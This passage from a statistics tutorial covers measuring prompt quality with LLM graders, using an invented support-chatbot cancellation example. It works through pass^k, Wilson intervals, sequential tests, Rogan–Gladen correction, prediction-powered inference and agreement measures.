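Some teams go further and require every case to pass. This seems sensible for serious faults, but it makes the test very sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of good replies, a perfect prompt has only about a 36% chance of passing all 50 cases (0.98⁵⁰). With the example grader, which wrongly fails 5%, the chance drops to 8%. An "all must pass" rule works better when the checks are ordinary code, such as a search for phone numbers, or when a person reads every failure before the team rejects the prompt.

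### Rerunning the same cases or drawing new ones

The binomial calculation assumes that all cases are equally hard. In a real test, the prompt may always handle a plain cancellation request correctly but mishandle half the messages that ask about both cancelling and refunds. The total then varies less when the team reruns the same 50 cases than when it collects 50 new ones.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation with a standard formula:

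total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from differences in difficulty between cases. Prediction variance comes from the different replies a model gives to the same case, and in a graded test it also includes the grader's random variation. Rerunning the same set of cases shows only prediction variance.

Here are three invented sets of 50 cases, each with an average pass rate of 90%. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of passes typically is from its average of 45.

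| Cases in the set | Spread when the team reruns them | Spread when it draws new cases from the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| All pass 90% of the time | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 40 always pass, 10 pass half the time | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 45 always pass, 5 always fail | 0 | 2.1 |

In the last row, the team would get 45 every time, which could make its test seem more precise than it is, since another 50 customers could easily include eight with the kind of request that always fails. Wang argues that prediction variance alone is enough only when a team cares about those specific questions and no others. A support prompt has to serve customers who aren't in the test, so the choice of cases matters too.

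This affects whether a team should test more cases or run more trials of each. Suppose it can grade 250 replies and its cases resemble those in the middle row. With five trials on each of 50 cases, the standard error of the pass rate is about 3.2 percentage points. With one trial on each of 250 different cases, it is 1.9 points. Repeated trials reduce the prediction variance but not the data variance. They are still useful when good cases are hard to write, and they show which requests get unreliable replies.

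### pass@k and pass^k

The two ways of combining repeated trials that Anthropic describes are called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If a single trial succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

With Anthropic's success rate of 75%, increasing the number of trials from three to ten lowers pass^k from about 42% (0.75³) to about 6% and raises pass@k from about 98% to almost 100%.

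Pass@k suits a coding tool because the user can run software tests on ten candidate solutions and keep one that works. A support prompt needs the stricter pass^k.

A team can't calculate either measure from its average pass rate if the cases differ in difficulty. In the set where 40 cases always pass and ten pass half the time, the average is 90%. Cubing that gives 73%, but the real pass^3 is 82.5%, because the 40 easy cases always pass all three trials and each hard case does so with probability 0.125 (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.825). The team has to count the cases that pass every trial.

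*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing companies' AI agents, uses pass^k as a release rule with three to five trials per case. The threshold is 100% for safety rules, limits on an agent's authority and rules about when it must refuse to act, and lower, such as 95%, for ordinary behaviour. The reasoning is that an agent that does something forbidden in one trial out of five would also do it with real customers. But five trials can still miss a rare fault. If a prompt leads the model to invent a refund policy in 5% of its replies to some request, five trials will miss this 77% of the time.

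The grader's errors also accumulate over repeated trials. If the example grader's errors were independent across trials, a perfect prompt would have a measured pass^3 of only 0.95³, or 86%, because the grader passes 95% of good replies. A prompt that never gave a good reply would have a measured pass@10 of 89%, because the grader wrongly passes 20% of bad replies and only one pass in ten trials is needed. Real graders tend to repeat the same mistakes on similar replies, which makes both effects weaker on most cases and much stronger on a few.

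### Confidence intervals and a third verdict

The number 45 out of 50 looks exact, but many different long-run pass rates could have produced it. A confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a March 2026 report on a program for testing AI agents, uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. For an observed rate p, n trials and 95% confidence (z = 1.96):

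- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 45 out of 50 the centre is 87.1% and the margin is 8.5 points, so the interval runs from 78.6% to 95.7%.

AgentAssay then gives one of three verdicts. The prompt passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", and the team needs more evidence. Bhardwaj's example is 45 out of 50 with a threshold of 85%, which is inconclusive. A result of 90 out of 100 is also inconclusive. At 180 out of 200, the lower end of the interval just reaches 85%, so the prompt passes.

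Under this rule, with the cancellation team's threshold of 90% and 50 replies, a prompt passes only if all 50 replies pass. A score of 40 or fewer is a fail, and anything from 41 to 49 is inconclusive. Since the example grader fails one good reply in 20, even a flawless prompt would get 50 out of 50 only 8% of the time. A team that wants a clear result needs several hundred cases or a lower standard, such as being confident that the rate is above 80%. The interval also allows only for chance, not for a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

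Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, tested a third verdict, "manual review", in a simulation. Their system helps consultants decide whether a new version of a company chatbot is good enough to replace the old one. It uses the test results to estimate the probability that the new version is more than three percentage points worse. At 80% or more the system blocks the release, and at 40% or more it asks a person to look. For comparison, a simple rule released any version whose observed pass rate was no more than three points below the old one's. With 50 cases, 1,000 simulated comparisons in each situation gave these results:

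| New version | Released by the simple rule | Released by AGO | Sent to a person | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 38.1% | 34.5% | 40.8% | 24.7% |
| Unchanged | 67.9% | 60.7% | 31.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 points better | 89.7% | 85.1% | 13.5% | 1.4% |

The extra verdict prevented only a few bad releases, and it sent almost a third of the unchanged versions to a person. With a less cautious setting, which triggered review only at 50%, AGO was sometimes no better than the simple rule. Adding cases helped more than switching to AGO. With 200 cases, the simple rule released 29.3% of the worse versions and AGO released 22.2%.

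AGO never counts a case as a pass if the grader's answer is garbled or a piece of evidence is missing, though the case can go to a person. This helps at any sample size because the consultants can tell a bad reply from a failed measurement.

### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

A team can also grade replies one at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI tests, notes that early stopping is reliable only with a rule designed for it. Stopping when the running pass rate looks good is unreliable because a small sample can more easily reach a high rate by chance. A prompt with an observed rate of 80% has a 5% chance of passing at least 45 of 50 cases, but a 38% chance of passing at least nine of its first ten.

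The best-known rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and AgentAssay also uses. After each reply, it compares how well two possible pass rates explain the results so far. For the cancellation prompt it could work like this:

1. The team chooses an acceptable rate, 90%, and an unacceptable one, 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a prompt at 90% and a 10% risk of accepting one at 80%.
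2. The running total starts at zero. A pass is slightly more likely at 90% than at 80%, so each pass changes the total by ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118. A failure is twice as likely at 80%, so each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693.
3. The risks determine the stopping points. The team accepts the prompt if the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, and rejects it if the total rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89.
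4. While the total is between those values, the team grades another reply.

Twenty passes in a row are enough to accept the prompt, and five failures in a row are enough to reject it. If the first 15 replies pass and the 16th fails, the failure cancels out about six passes. The total goes from −1.77 to −1.07, and the prompt needs ten more passes to be accepted.

Bhardwaj gives average lengths of about 52 replies for a prompt at 90% and 34 for one at 80%, but Bhardwaj's own formula gives about 54 for both. A prompt at about 85% takes longest, around 80 replies on average, because its results fit 80% and 90% about equally well. The cancellation team could therefore use up its 50 cases without an answer, and would then have to add cases or treat the result as inconclusive.

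The order of the cases also matters. If the file begins with 20 simple requests to cancel, the test may accept the prompt before reaching an awkward one, so the software should shuffle the cases first.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that uses a different stopping rule. The program runs trials until the estimated score is precise enough, for example until the range of plausible values is no more than five percentage points wide. In tests on nine set-ups, with about 200 questions and ten trials per question, the rule would have cut the roughly 2,000 planned trials by between 57% and 97%. The final score changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores near the middle of the scale needed the most trials.

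These savings apply to large tests. In the three set-ups with right/wrong answers, the program still used roughly 320 to 820 trials, far more than the cancellation team's 50. Pilditch also compared each shortened test with its full version, so the results show that little precision was lost, but not that the grades were right.

### How many trials it takes to detect a decline

AgentAssay's main purpose is to find out whether a change has made an AI agent worse. According to Bhardwaj, detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 trials, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. That figure is right only in a special case. If the team knows for certain that the old pass rate was 90%, and wants to detect a fall to 80%, the calculation is

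((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 101 trials

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the bell curve values for the 5% and 10% risks. Bhardwaj gives a general formula for the figure of 100, but at a pass rate of 90% it produces 190.

In practice a team has only an estimate of the old rate, from an earlier test that was also subject to chance. The old prompt might have scored 90% by luck. Both results now contribute uncertainty, and AgentAssay has a separate formula for this situation:

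trials per version = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 215

That makes 430 trials in total. Detecting a drop of only five points, from 90% to 85%, would take about 745 trials per version. If the team had tested the old prompt on only 50 cases, that result would be too uncertain to detect a 10-point drop at these error rates, no matter how many trials they ran with the new prompt.

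An imperfect grader further increases the number of trials needed. With the example grader, a true fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 87.5% to 80%, and detecting it takes about 410 trials per version instead of 215. Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce all these trial counts.

Bhardwaj presents cost as the main obstacle. If one run of a complex agent costs $5 to $15, running 50 scenarios 100 times each costs $25,000 to $75,000. But AgentAssay's own 7,605 trials, which covered five models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and programming), cost only $227 in total. At such prices, a team testing a support prompt is more likely to lack good test cases than money.

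In the experiments that compared testing methods, sequential testing needed 22 trials on average instead of a fixed 100. But every agent passed every trial, so the test always stopped at about the earliest possible point. The experiment therefore measured how quickly the method accepts an agent that never fails, not how well it detects one that has got worse. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced faults are in preparation.

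AgentAssay also records a "behavioural fingerprint" of each run, which includes features such as output length and the tools the agent used. Fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass/fail results detected none. Since the pass rate stayed at 100%, those changes weren't failures. Fingerprints might give an early warning, but a prompt that starts to produce shorter replies hasn't necessarily become worse. AgentAssay's most striking claim, a 100% saving, comes from analysing recordings of earlier runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges that recordings of an old version can't show how a new one behaves, so a team that has edited its prompt still has to run the new version.

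AgentAssay treats the agent and the grader as one random process, so a stricter grader looks the same as a worse agent. Bhardwaj recommends checking outputs with ordinary code where possible and otherwise grading each output several times.

### Reliability coefficients that mostly describe the replies

Some teams report a reliability coefficient alongside the pass rate, as examination boards do. These coefficients come from classical test theory, the traditional mathematics of educational testing, and many can be calculated without human labels. Zhu shows that three of them can be almost unrelated to the grader's quality.

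One is KR-20, which measures whether the items on a checklist tend to agree about which answers are good:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) for all items ÷ variance of the total scores)

K is the number of items and p is the share of answers that meet an item. In Zhu's experiment K was 10, and each point was present in about 55% of the answers, so the sum of p(1 − p) over the items was about 2.47. The variance of the correct total scores was about 4.67, which makes KR-20 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52. This is the value for a perfect grader, because the calculation uses only the correct verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.7% of the individual points wrong, and its verdicts gave almost exactly the same value.

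KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. If the variance had been 2.6 instead of 4.67, the perfect grader's KR-20 would have been about 0.06. In Zhu's simulations, a grader with a constant error rate of 4.7% produced values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on the set of answers. A support prompt that is nearly ready for release produces mostly good replies, so its KR-20 could be very low even if the grader made no mistakes.

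The other two statistics take the pass mark into account, so they are easy to mistake for the accuracy of pass/fail verdicts. The dependability index compares how far scores are from the pass mark with how much they would vary if the checklist had different items. At the four pass marks, it was between 0.52 and 0.74 for Claude Haiku 4.5, although 90% to 96% of the grader's verdicts were correct. For perfect verdicts, it was only 0.54 to 0.68. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often an answer would get the right result if the checklist were a random sample from a longer list. With a pass mark of 5, it was higher for the grader (0.81) than for perfect verdicts (0.78).

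Zhu tested only one grader, and the answers repeated the checklist sentences word for word, which probably made grading easier than in a real test. But the main argument follows from the formulas, so it would hold for any grader. A team that has correct labels for some answers can count the wrong passes and wrong fails for each checklist line. In Zhu's experiment, the grader marked 10.4% of missing points as present and 0.1% of present points as missing, so more answers passed than should have. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so those lines would be the first to rewrite.

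## Measuring the grader against human labels and correcting the pass rate

To find out how often its grader is wrong, the cancellation team needs people to judge some of the replies the grader has judged. Replies with both a human label and a grader verdict form a calibration set. The team can use this set to improve the rubric, and then to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity and correct the pass rate.

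### Labelling replies and keeping some aside

The work goes roughly like this:

1. The team collects saved replies. A prompt that is nearly ready produces few bad ones, so the team adds some from earlier drafts.
2. People label each reply pass or fail without seeing the grader's verdict, which might influence them.
3. The team splits the labelled replies at random into a tuning set and a held-out set.
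4. It runs the grader on the tuning set, reads the disagreements, rewrites the rubric and tries again.
5. Once the rubric is final, the team runs the grader on the held-out set and estimates the error rates from those results alone.

The held-out set is necessary because a rubric can do well on the tuning set by luck. Suppose the team tries five versions of its rubric on 40 replies, and each version would agree with people 85% of the time in the long run. Any one version has a 13% chance of agreeing on at least 37 of the 40. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of them would score 37 or more. Real versions share many mistakes, which lowers that chance, but the best version's score is still likely to be too high.

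The same thing happens if the team looks at the held-out results, edits the rubric and tests it on the held-out set again. After a few rounds, the held-out set has become a second tuning set and the team needs new labels.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that software for building graders rarely separates the labelled outputs used to tune a grader from those used to test it. Researchers sometimes do this themselves. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 model outputs to tune a grader's instructions and another 108 to test it. The labellers could not see the grader's early scores or the names of the models that wrote the outputs.

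The way replies are chosen for labeling also affects the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A team short of bad examples might label 50 replies that the grader passed and 50 that it failed. Suppose these come from a large batch in which 80% of the replies are good, and the grader has the illustrative sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80 used throughout. On average, the 100 replies will include 57.5 good ones, of which the grader passed 47.5, and 42.5 bad ones, of which it failed 40. The team would then estimate a sensitivity of 0.83 instead of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.94 instead of 0.80. Labeling a random sample from the batch avoids this bias.

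### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the held-out set has 100 replies with these (invented) results:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| People fail | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The sensitivity is 76/80, or 0.95, and the specificity is 16/20, or 0.80. The grader agrees with people on 76 + 16 = 92 of the 100 replies, only 12 more than a grader that passed every reply would.

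Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

People and the grader each pass 80% of the replies. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass a reply 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Their actual agreement is 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. For the grader that passes everything, chance agreement is 80%, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0.

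Nearly the same agreement rate can give a different kappa when chance agreement differs. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write programs that find faults in code, reports 92.7% agreement between its grader and the majority label from three people over 600 judgments. The majority label was positive in 332 cases and the grader's label in 334, so chance agreement was only 50.6% and kappa was 0.85.

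Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad replies, even when the grader stays the same. The example grader would give these results on different sets:

| Share of good replies | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 92% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 94% | 0.55 |

A team that switched to a better prompt would see agreement rise and kappa fall, although the grader had not changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0.75 for the example grader in every row of the table, and 0 for a grader that passes everything.

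### Whether 40 labels and 90% agreement are enough

Promptfoo recommends labelling 30 to 50 varied examples and rewording the rubric until the grader agrees with people more than 90% of the time. It also recommends checking agreement on a held-out set, because a much lower rate there suggests that the rubric fits the tuning examples too closely.

This is a reasonable way to catch a bad rubric, but it gives only a rough idea of how accurate the grader is. If the grader is right on 36 of 40 replies, exactly 90%, the Wilson interval from the previous section runs from about 77% to 96%, so the grader could be wrong on anywhere from one in 25 replies to almost a quarter of them.

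The agreement rate also hides which kind of mistake the grader makes. Suppose 32 of the 40 replies are good and 8 are bad. Here are two graders that both get 36 right:

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies it passes | 32 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| Bad replies it fails | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Observed pass rate if the true rate is 90% | 95% | 78.75% |

With a passing threshold of 45 out of 50, this prompt would usually pass under the lenient grader and fail under the strict one. If more than 90% of the labelled examples are good, a grader that passes everything meets Promptfoo's target.

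Even 100 labels leave a good deal of doubt, especially about specificity. The 95% interval for 76 out of 80 is about 88% to 98%, but for 16 out of 20 it is about 58% to 92%. To estimate more precisely how often the grader misses a fault, the team needs to label more bad replies.

For later monitoring, Promptfoo advises rerunning the held-out set every week and investigating any shift of more than 0.1 in the average score. With 20 held-out replies graded pass or fail, only three verdicts need to change in the same direction to exceed that threshold, and ordinary flips could cause this.

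### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once the team knows the grader's error rates, it can estimate the true pass rate from the observed one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The earlier formula for the observed pass rate can be rearranged as

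observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

With the example grader, this is 0.20 + 0.75 × true rate. Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed pass rate of 0.875, the corrected rate is (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 0.675 ÷ 0.75 = 0.90, which is the true rate that produced 0.875.

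| Passes out of 50 | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% |
| 43 | 86% | 88% |
| 44 | 88% | 90.7% |
| 45 | 90% | 93.3% |
| 47 | 94% | 98.7% |
| 48 | 96% | 101.3%, cut to 100% |

A team that wants a true rate of 90% should therefore require 44 passes from this grader, not 45. The last row gives an impossible true rate. This can happen when the 50 replies contain fewer grading errors than usual by chance, or when the estimated error rates are slightly off.

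The correction's weak point is that dividing by J magnifies chance errors in the observed rate. An error of one point becomes 1.33 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.75, and five points when J is 0.2. If J is zero, the grader passes good and bad replies equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

Some companies correct the rate only when necessary. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of the content its users see breaks its rules. Before launch, the company compares the model's results with the majority label of three people. Afterwards, it keeps sending a random sample to human reviewers. It normally reports the uncorrected figure internally, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the model's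 false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate of violations.

False alarms matter so much there because violations are rare. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half the items it flags are harmless. For the cancellation team, a failed reply is the equivalent of a violation. Its grader wrongly fails 5% of good replies and the measured failure rate is 12.5%, so by Pinterest's rule the team should certainly correct that rate.

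### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give this approximate formula, where n is the number of test replies, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad replies in the calibration set:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed)/n + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] ÷ J²

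Suppose the grader passes 175 of 200 test replies, and the team takes the error rates from its 100 labels:

- Test replies: 0.875 × 0.125 ÷ 200 = 0.000547
- Sensitivity: 0.9² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 80 = 0.000481
- Specificity: 0.1² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 20 = 0.000080

The sum is 0.001108. Dividing it by 0.75² gives 0.00197, whose square root is 0.044. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.087, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples, which move the lower end to 0.80. The prompt's true pass rate could therefore be well below the team's standard or nearly perfect.

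The team knows the grader's specificity only roughly, but this adds little uncertainty here because so few of the replies are bad. It would matter much more for a prompt with a low pass rate. Lee and colleagues use this relationship to decide how many good and bad replies to label. They suggest starting with about ten of each, estimating the error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. For the example grader, their rule gives 78 good replies and 22 bad ones per hundred, close to the mix in the table.

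A confidence interval that ignores the grader's errors is shorter, but it usually misses the true pass rate. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 tests for each of 21 true pass rates, using a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Each test had 1,000 replies and 200 calibration labels. Ordinary 95% intervals around the observed rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where false passes and false fails cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

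### Using the human labels directly

The team could also skip calibration and have people label 100 random replies from the prompt it wants to test. If the true pass rate is 90%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or about ±0.06. This is narrower than the ±0.087 above, and it requires the same number of human labels and no grader.

| Use of 100 human labels | Replies graded | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
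| Calibration and correction | 50 | ±0.137 |
| Calibration and correction | 200 | ±0.087 |
| Calibration and correction | unlimited | ±0.062 |
| Labelling the prompt's own replies | none | ±0.059 |

Even unlimited grading doesn't quite catch up, since the uncertainty about the grader's error rates remains.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader does better than human labels alone, assuming that grading costs nothing and the team has many labels. The grader has to be accurate, and the true pass rate can't be too close to 0% or 100%. Human labels alone are already precise near those ends because almost every reply gets the same label. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the grader to help at all. At 90% each, it helps for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. The example grader helps between 32.5% and 87.5%, so it would be useful for an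 early draft of the cancellation prompt but not for one at 90%.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on public votes from Chatbot Arena, which they treated as correct labels. None of the seven, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another set of answers with human preferences, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to help estimate how often people preferred GPT-4's answers. So the same grader can be worth using on one task and not on another.

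Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena by estimating the win rates of six chatbots, using GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and 10% of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction removed most of the average error for every chatbot, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

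Correction can also make rankings less accurate when the grader is already good and human labels are scarce. With GPT-4.1 as the grader and the smaller calibration set, the raw win rates put all six chatbots in the right order in 86% of the splits, but the corrected rates did so in only 46%. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, the corrected rates gave the right order in 75% of the splits, compared with 61% for the raw rates. For Gemini 3 Flash, whose raw rates never gave the right order, correction helped even with the smaller calibration set, giving the right order in 37% of the splits.

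Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels make the interval shorter than 0.1. This is a special case. The observed rate of 0.3 and specificity of 0.7 give a corrected rate of zero, so the software cuts off half of the interval. Their formula also seems to require about 180 labels of each kind, rather than 200 in total, to get below 0.1. For the cancellation prompt at a true rate of 90%, an interval of ±0.05 takes about 150 calibration labels with unlimited grading, or about 220 with 1,000 graded replies. Labelling the prompt's replies directly takes about 140 labels.

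More recently, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with stronger models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. They then calculated how many human labels it takes to reach the same precision by calibrating the grader and by checking answers directly. Calibrating the grader took fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, a test of university-level knowledge, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images.

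A grader's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether a pairing of grader and model would save human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 graded about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Its grades were right 89% of the time, and it needed about 30% fewer labels than direct checking.

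These figures favour the grader in one respect, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to label. If 90% of replies are truly good, a team would have to label about 200 random replies to find 20 bad ones. But checking answers to multiple-choice questions that the grader must solve itself is probably harder than checking a support reply against four permitted facts.

The main argument for calibration is that the team can reuse the labels. Labelling 100 replies from each of ten prompt versions takes 1,000 labels, while one calibration set of 100 might serve all ten. This depends on the grader making the same kinds of mistakes on every version.

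### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, the grader judges every reply, people label a random sample, and the team adds to the grader's overall pass rate the human pass rate minus the grader's pass rate in that sample. Suppose the grader passes 87.5% of 1,000 replies. In a random sample of 100, people pass 89 and the grader passes 87, a difference of two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 89.5%. An improved version, PPI++, also weights the grader's verdicts by how closely they follow the human labels. If the verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, the estimate is the human pass rate in the sample.

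The gain depends on the correlation r between verdicts and labels. Arawjo gives a formula for how many labels each human label is worth:

value of one label = 1 ÷ (1 − r² × (1 − share of replies with a human label))

For the example grader at a true rate of 90%, r² is about 0.46. If people label 100 of 1,000 replies, each label counts as 1 ÷ (1 − 0.46 × 0.9), or about 1.7 labels, and the margin of error shrinks from ±0.059 to about ±0.045. That is smaller than the margin for either calibration or human labels alone in the table above. Arawjo considers the method worthwhile when r² is at least 0.4, advises against using a grader at all when r² is below 0.2, and sets a minimum of 15 human labels.

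*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the assumptions of both hold. The team can make its estimate still more precise by choosing which cases people label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of cases where the grader predicts those ratings poorly. In the cancellation test, those might be messages that also contain a question about refunds. The team would then have to weight the results so that these cases don't count too much in the total.

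Arawjo also warns against the common shortcut of reporting a grader's high agreement with people and then treating its raw scores as human ones. The example grader agrees with people 92% of the time, but it still gives a pass rate of 87.5% for a prompt whose true pass rate is 90%.

### When the test replies differ from the labelled ones

Each method assumes that something stays the same between the labelled replies and the ones in the test.

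| Method | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The share of good replies |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average difference between human labels and the grader's verdicts |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | The grader's sensitivity and specificity |

If people label a random sample of the test replies, all three conditions hold, apart from random sampling error. The conditions matter when a team reuses old labels instead.

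Suppose the cancellation team reuses its table of 100 labels, in which 80% of the replies are good, for a new prompt with a true rate of 90%. In the table, people and the grader each passed 80 replies, so the average difference is zero and prediction-powered inference would leave the observed rate of 87.5% unchanged. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the right answer, 90%, because it doesn't require the share of good replies to be the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and in their simulations it was the only method they compared that stayed accurate when that share changed.

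But the new prompt may also change the grader's error rates. Perhaps its replies use freer wording, such as "choose to cancel", and the grader wrongly fails 10% of the good ones instead of 5%. The observed rate is then 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.83. Using the old sensitivity, the team would calculate a true rate of (0.83 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75 = 84%, when it is actually 90%.

Fiedler found a much larger change in J between two small models that answered the same MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the gap was similar (0.53 against 0.18). In mathematics, the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. At a J of 0.09, the Rogan–Gladen correction multiplies every error by about 11, and Fiedler's corrected intervals for Gemma 3 12B's biology score covered most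 of the range from 0 to 1. PPI++, using labels from each model's own answers, gave the most accurate estimates overall.

If the cancellation team changes the model that writes the replies, it shouldn't assume the old error rates still apply. A small edit to the instructions is less risky, but the team should still label some new replies and compare the error rates. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, which would help if the new prompt mainly changes reply length. Errors in the correction can be especially misleading when a team compares two prompts.

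### Errors in the human labels

All these calculations treat the human label as correct. People overlook things too, and a few wrong labels can make a grader look much worse than it is.

Suppose the 100 replies really include 80 good ones and 20 bad ones, and the reviewers mislabel 5% of each. They mark four good replies as fails and one bad reply as a pass, so they label 23 replies "fail", of which only 19 are bad. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', it fails about 15.4 of the 23, so its specificity appears to be 67% instead of 80%. Its apparent sensitivity barely changes, from 95% to 94%. Specificity drops more because bad replies are rare, so the four mislabelled good ones make up a large share of the replies labelled "fail".

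Mistakes that the grader and the human reviewer share have the opposite effect, making the grader look more accurate than it is. The grader in the table wrongly passes four bad replies. If those replies contain a plausible invented step, such as "enter your password again", a tired reviewer might pass two of them as well. The table would then show 18 bad replies, of which the grader failed 16, for a specificity of 89%.

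Choi and colleagues show how to account for human error. If the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct the human pass rate in the same way as the grader's. Correcting the grader's error rates also requires assuming that people and the grader make unrelated mistakes on replies of the same true quality, which doesn't hold in the "password" example. If nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, one label per reply isn't enough to determine the true pass rate, however many replies they label.

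Comparing reviewers with each other shows how clear the task is. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, the grader's kappa with a human expert was 0.52 on one label, and two experts reached only 0.54 with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give in to misleading arguments, reports a kappa of 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the grader. Both studies attribute much of the disagreement to labels that are hard to apply. That is plausible, but the 0.395 comes from only 30 items, and similar kappas don't show that the grader and the people make the same mistakes.

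When reviewers disagree this much, rewriting the grader's instructions can't fix the problem. The cancellation team first has to agree on the right verdict, for example on whether a reply may tell a customer to "check your email for confirmation", and write that decision into the rubric that both the reviewers and the grader use.

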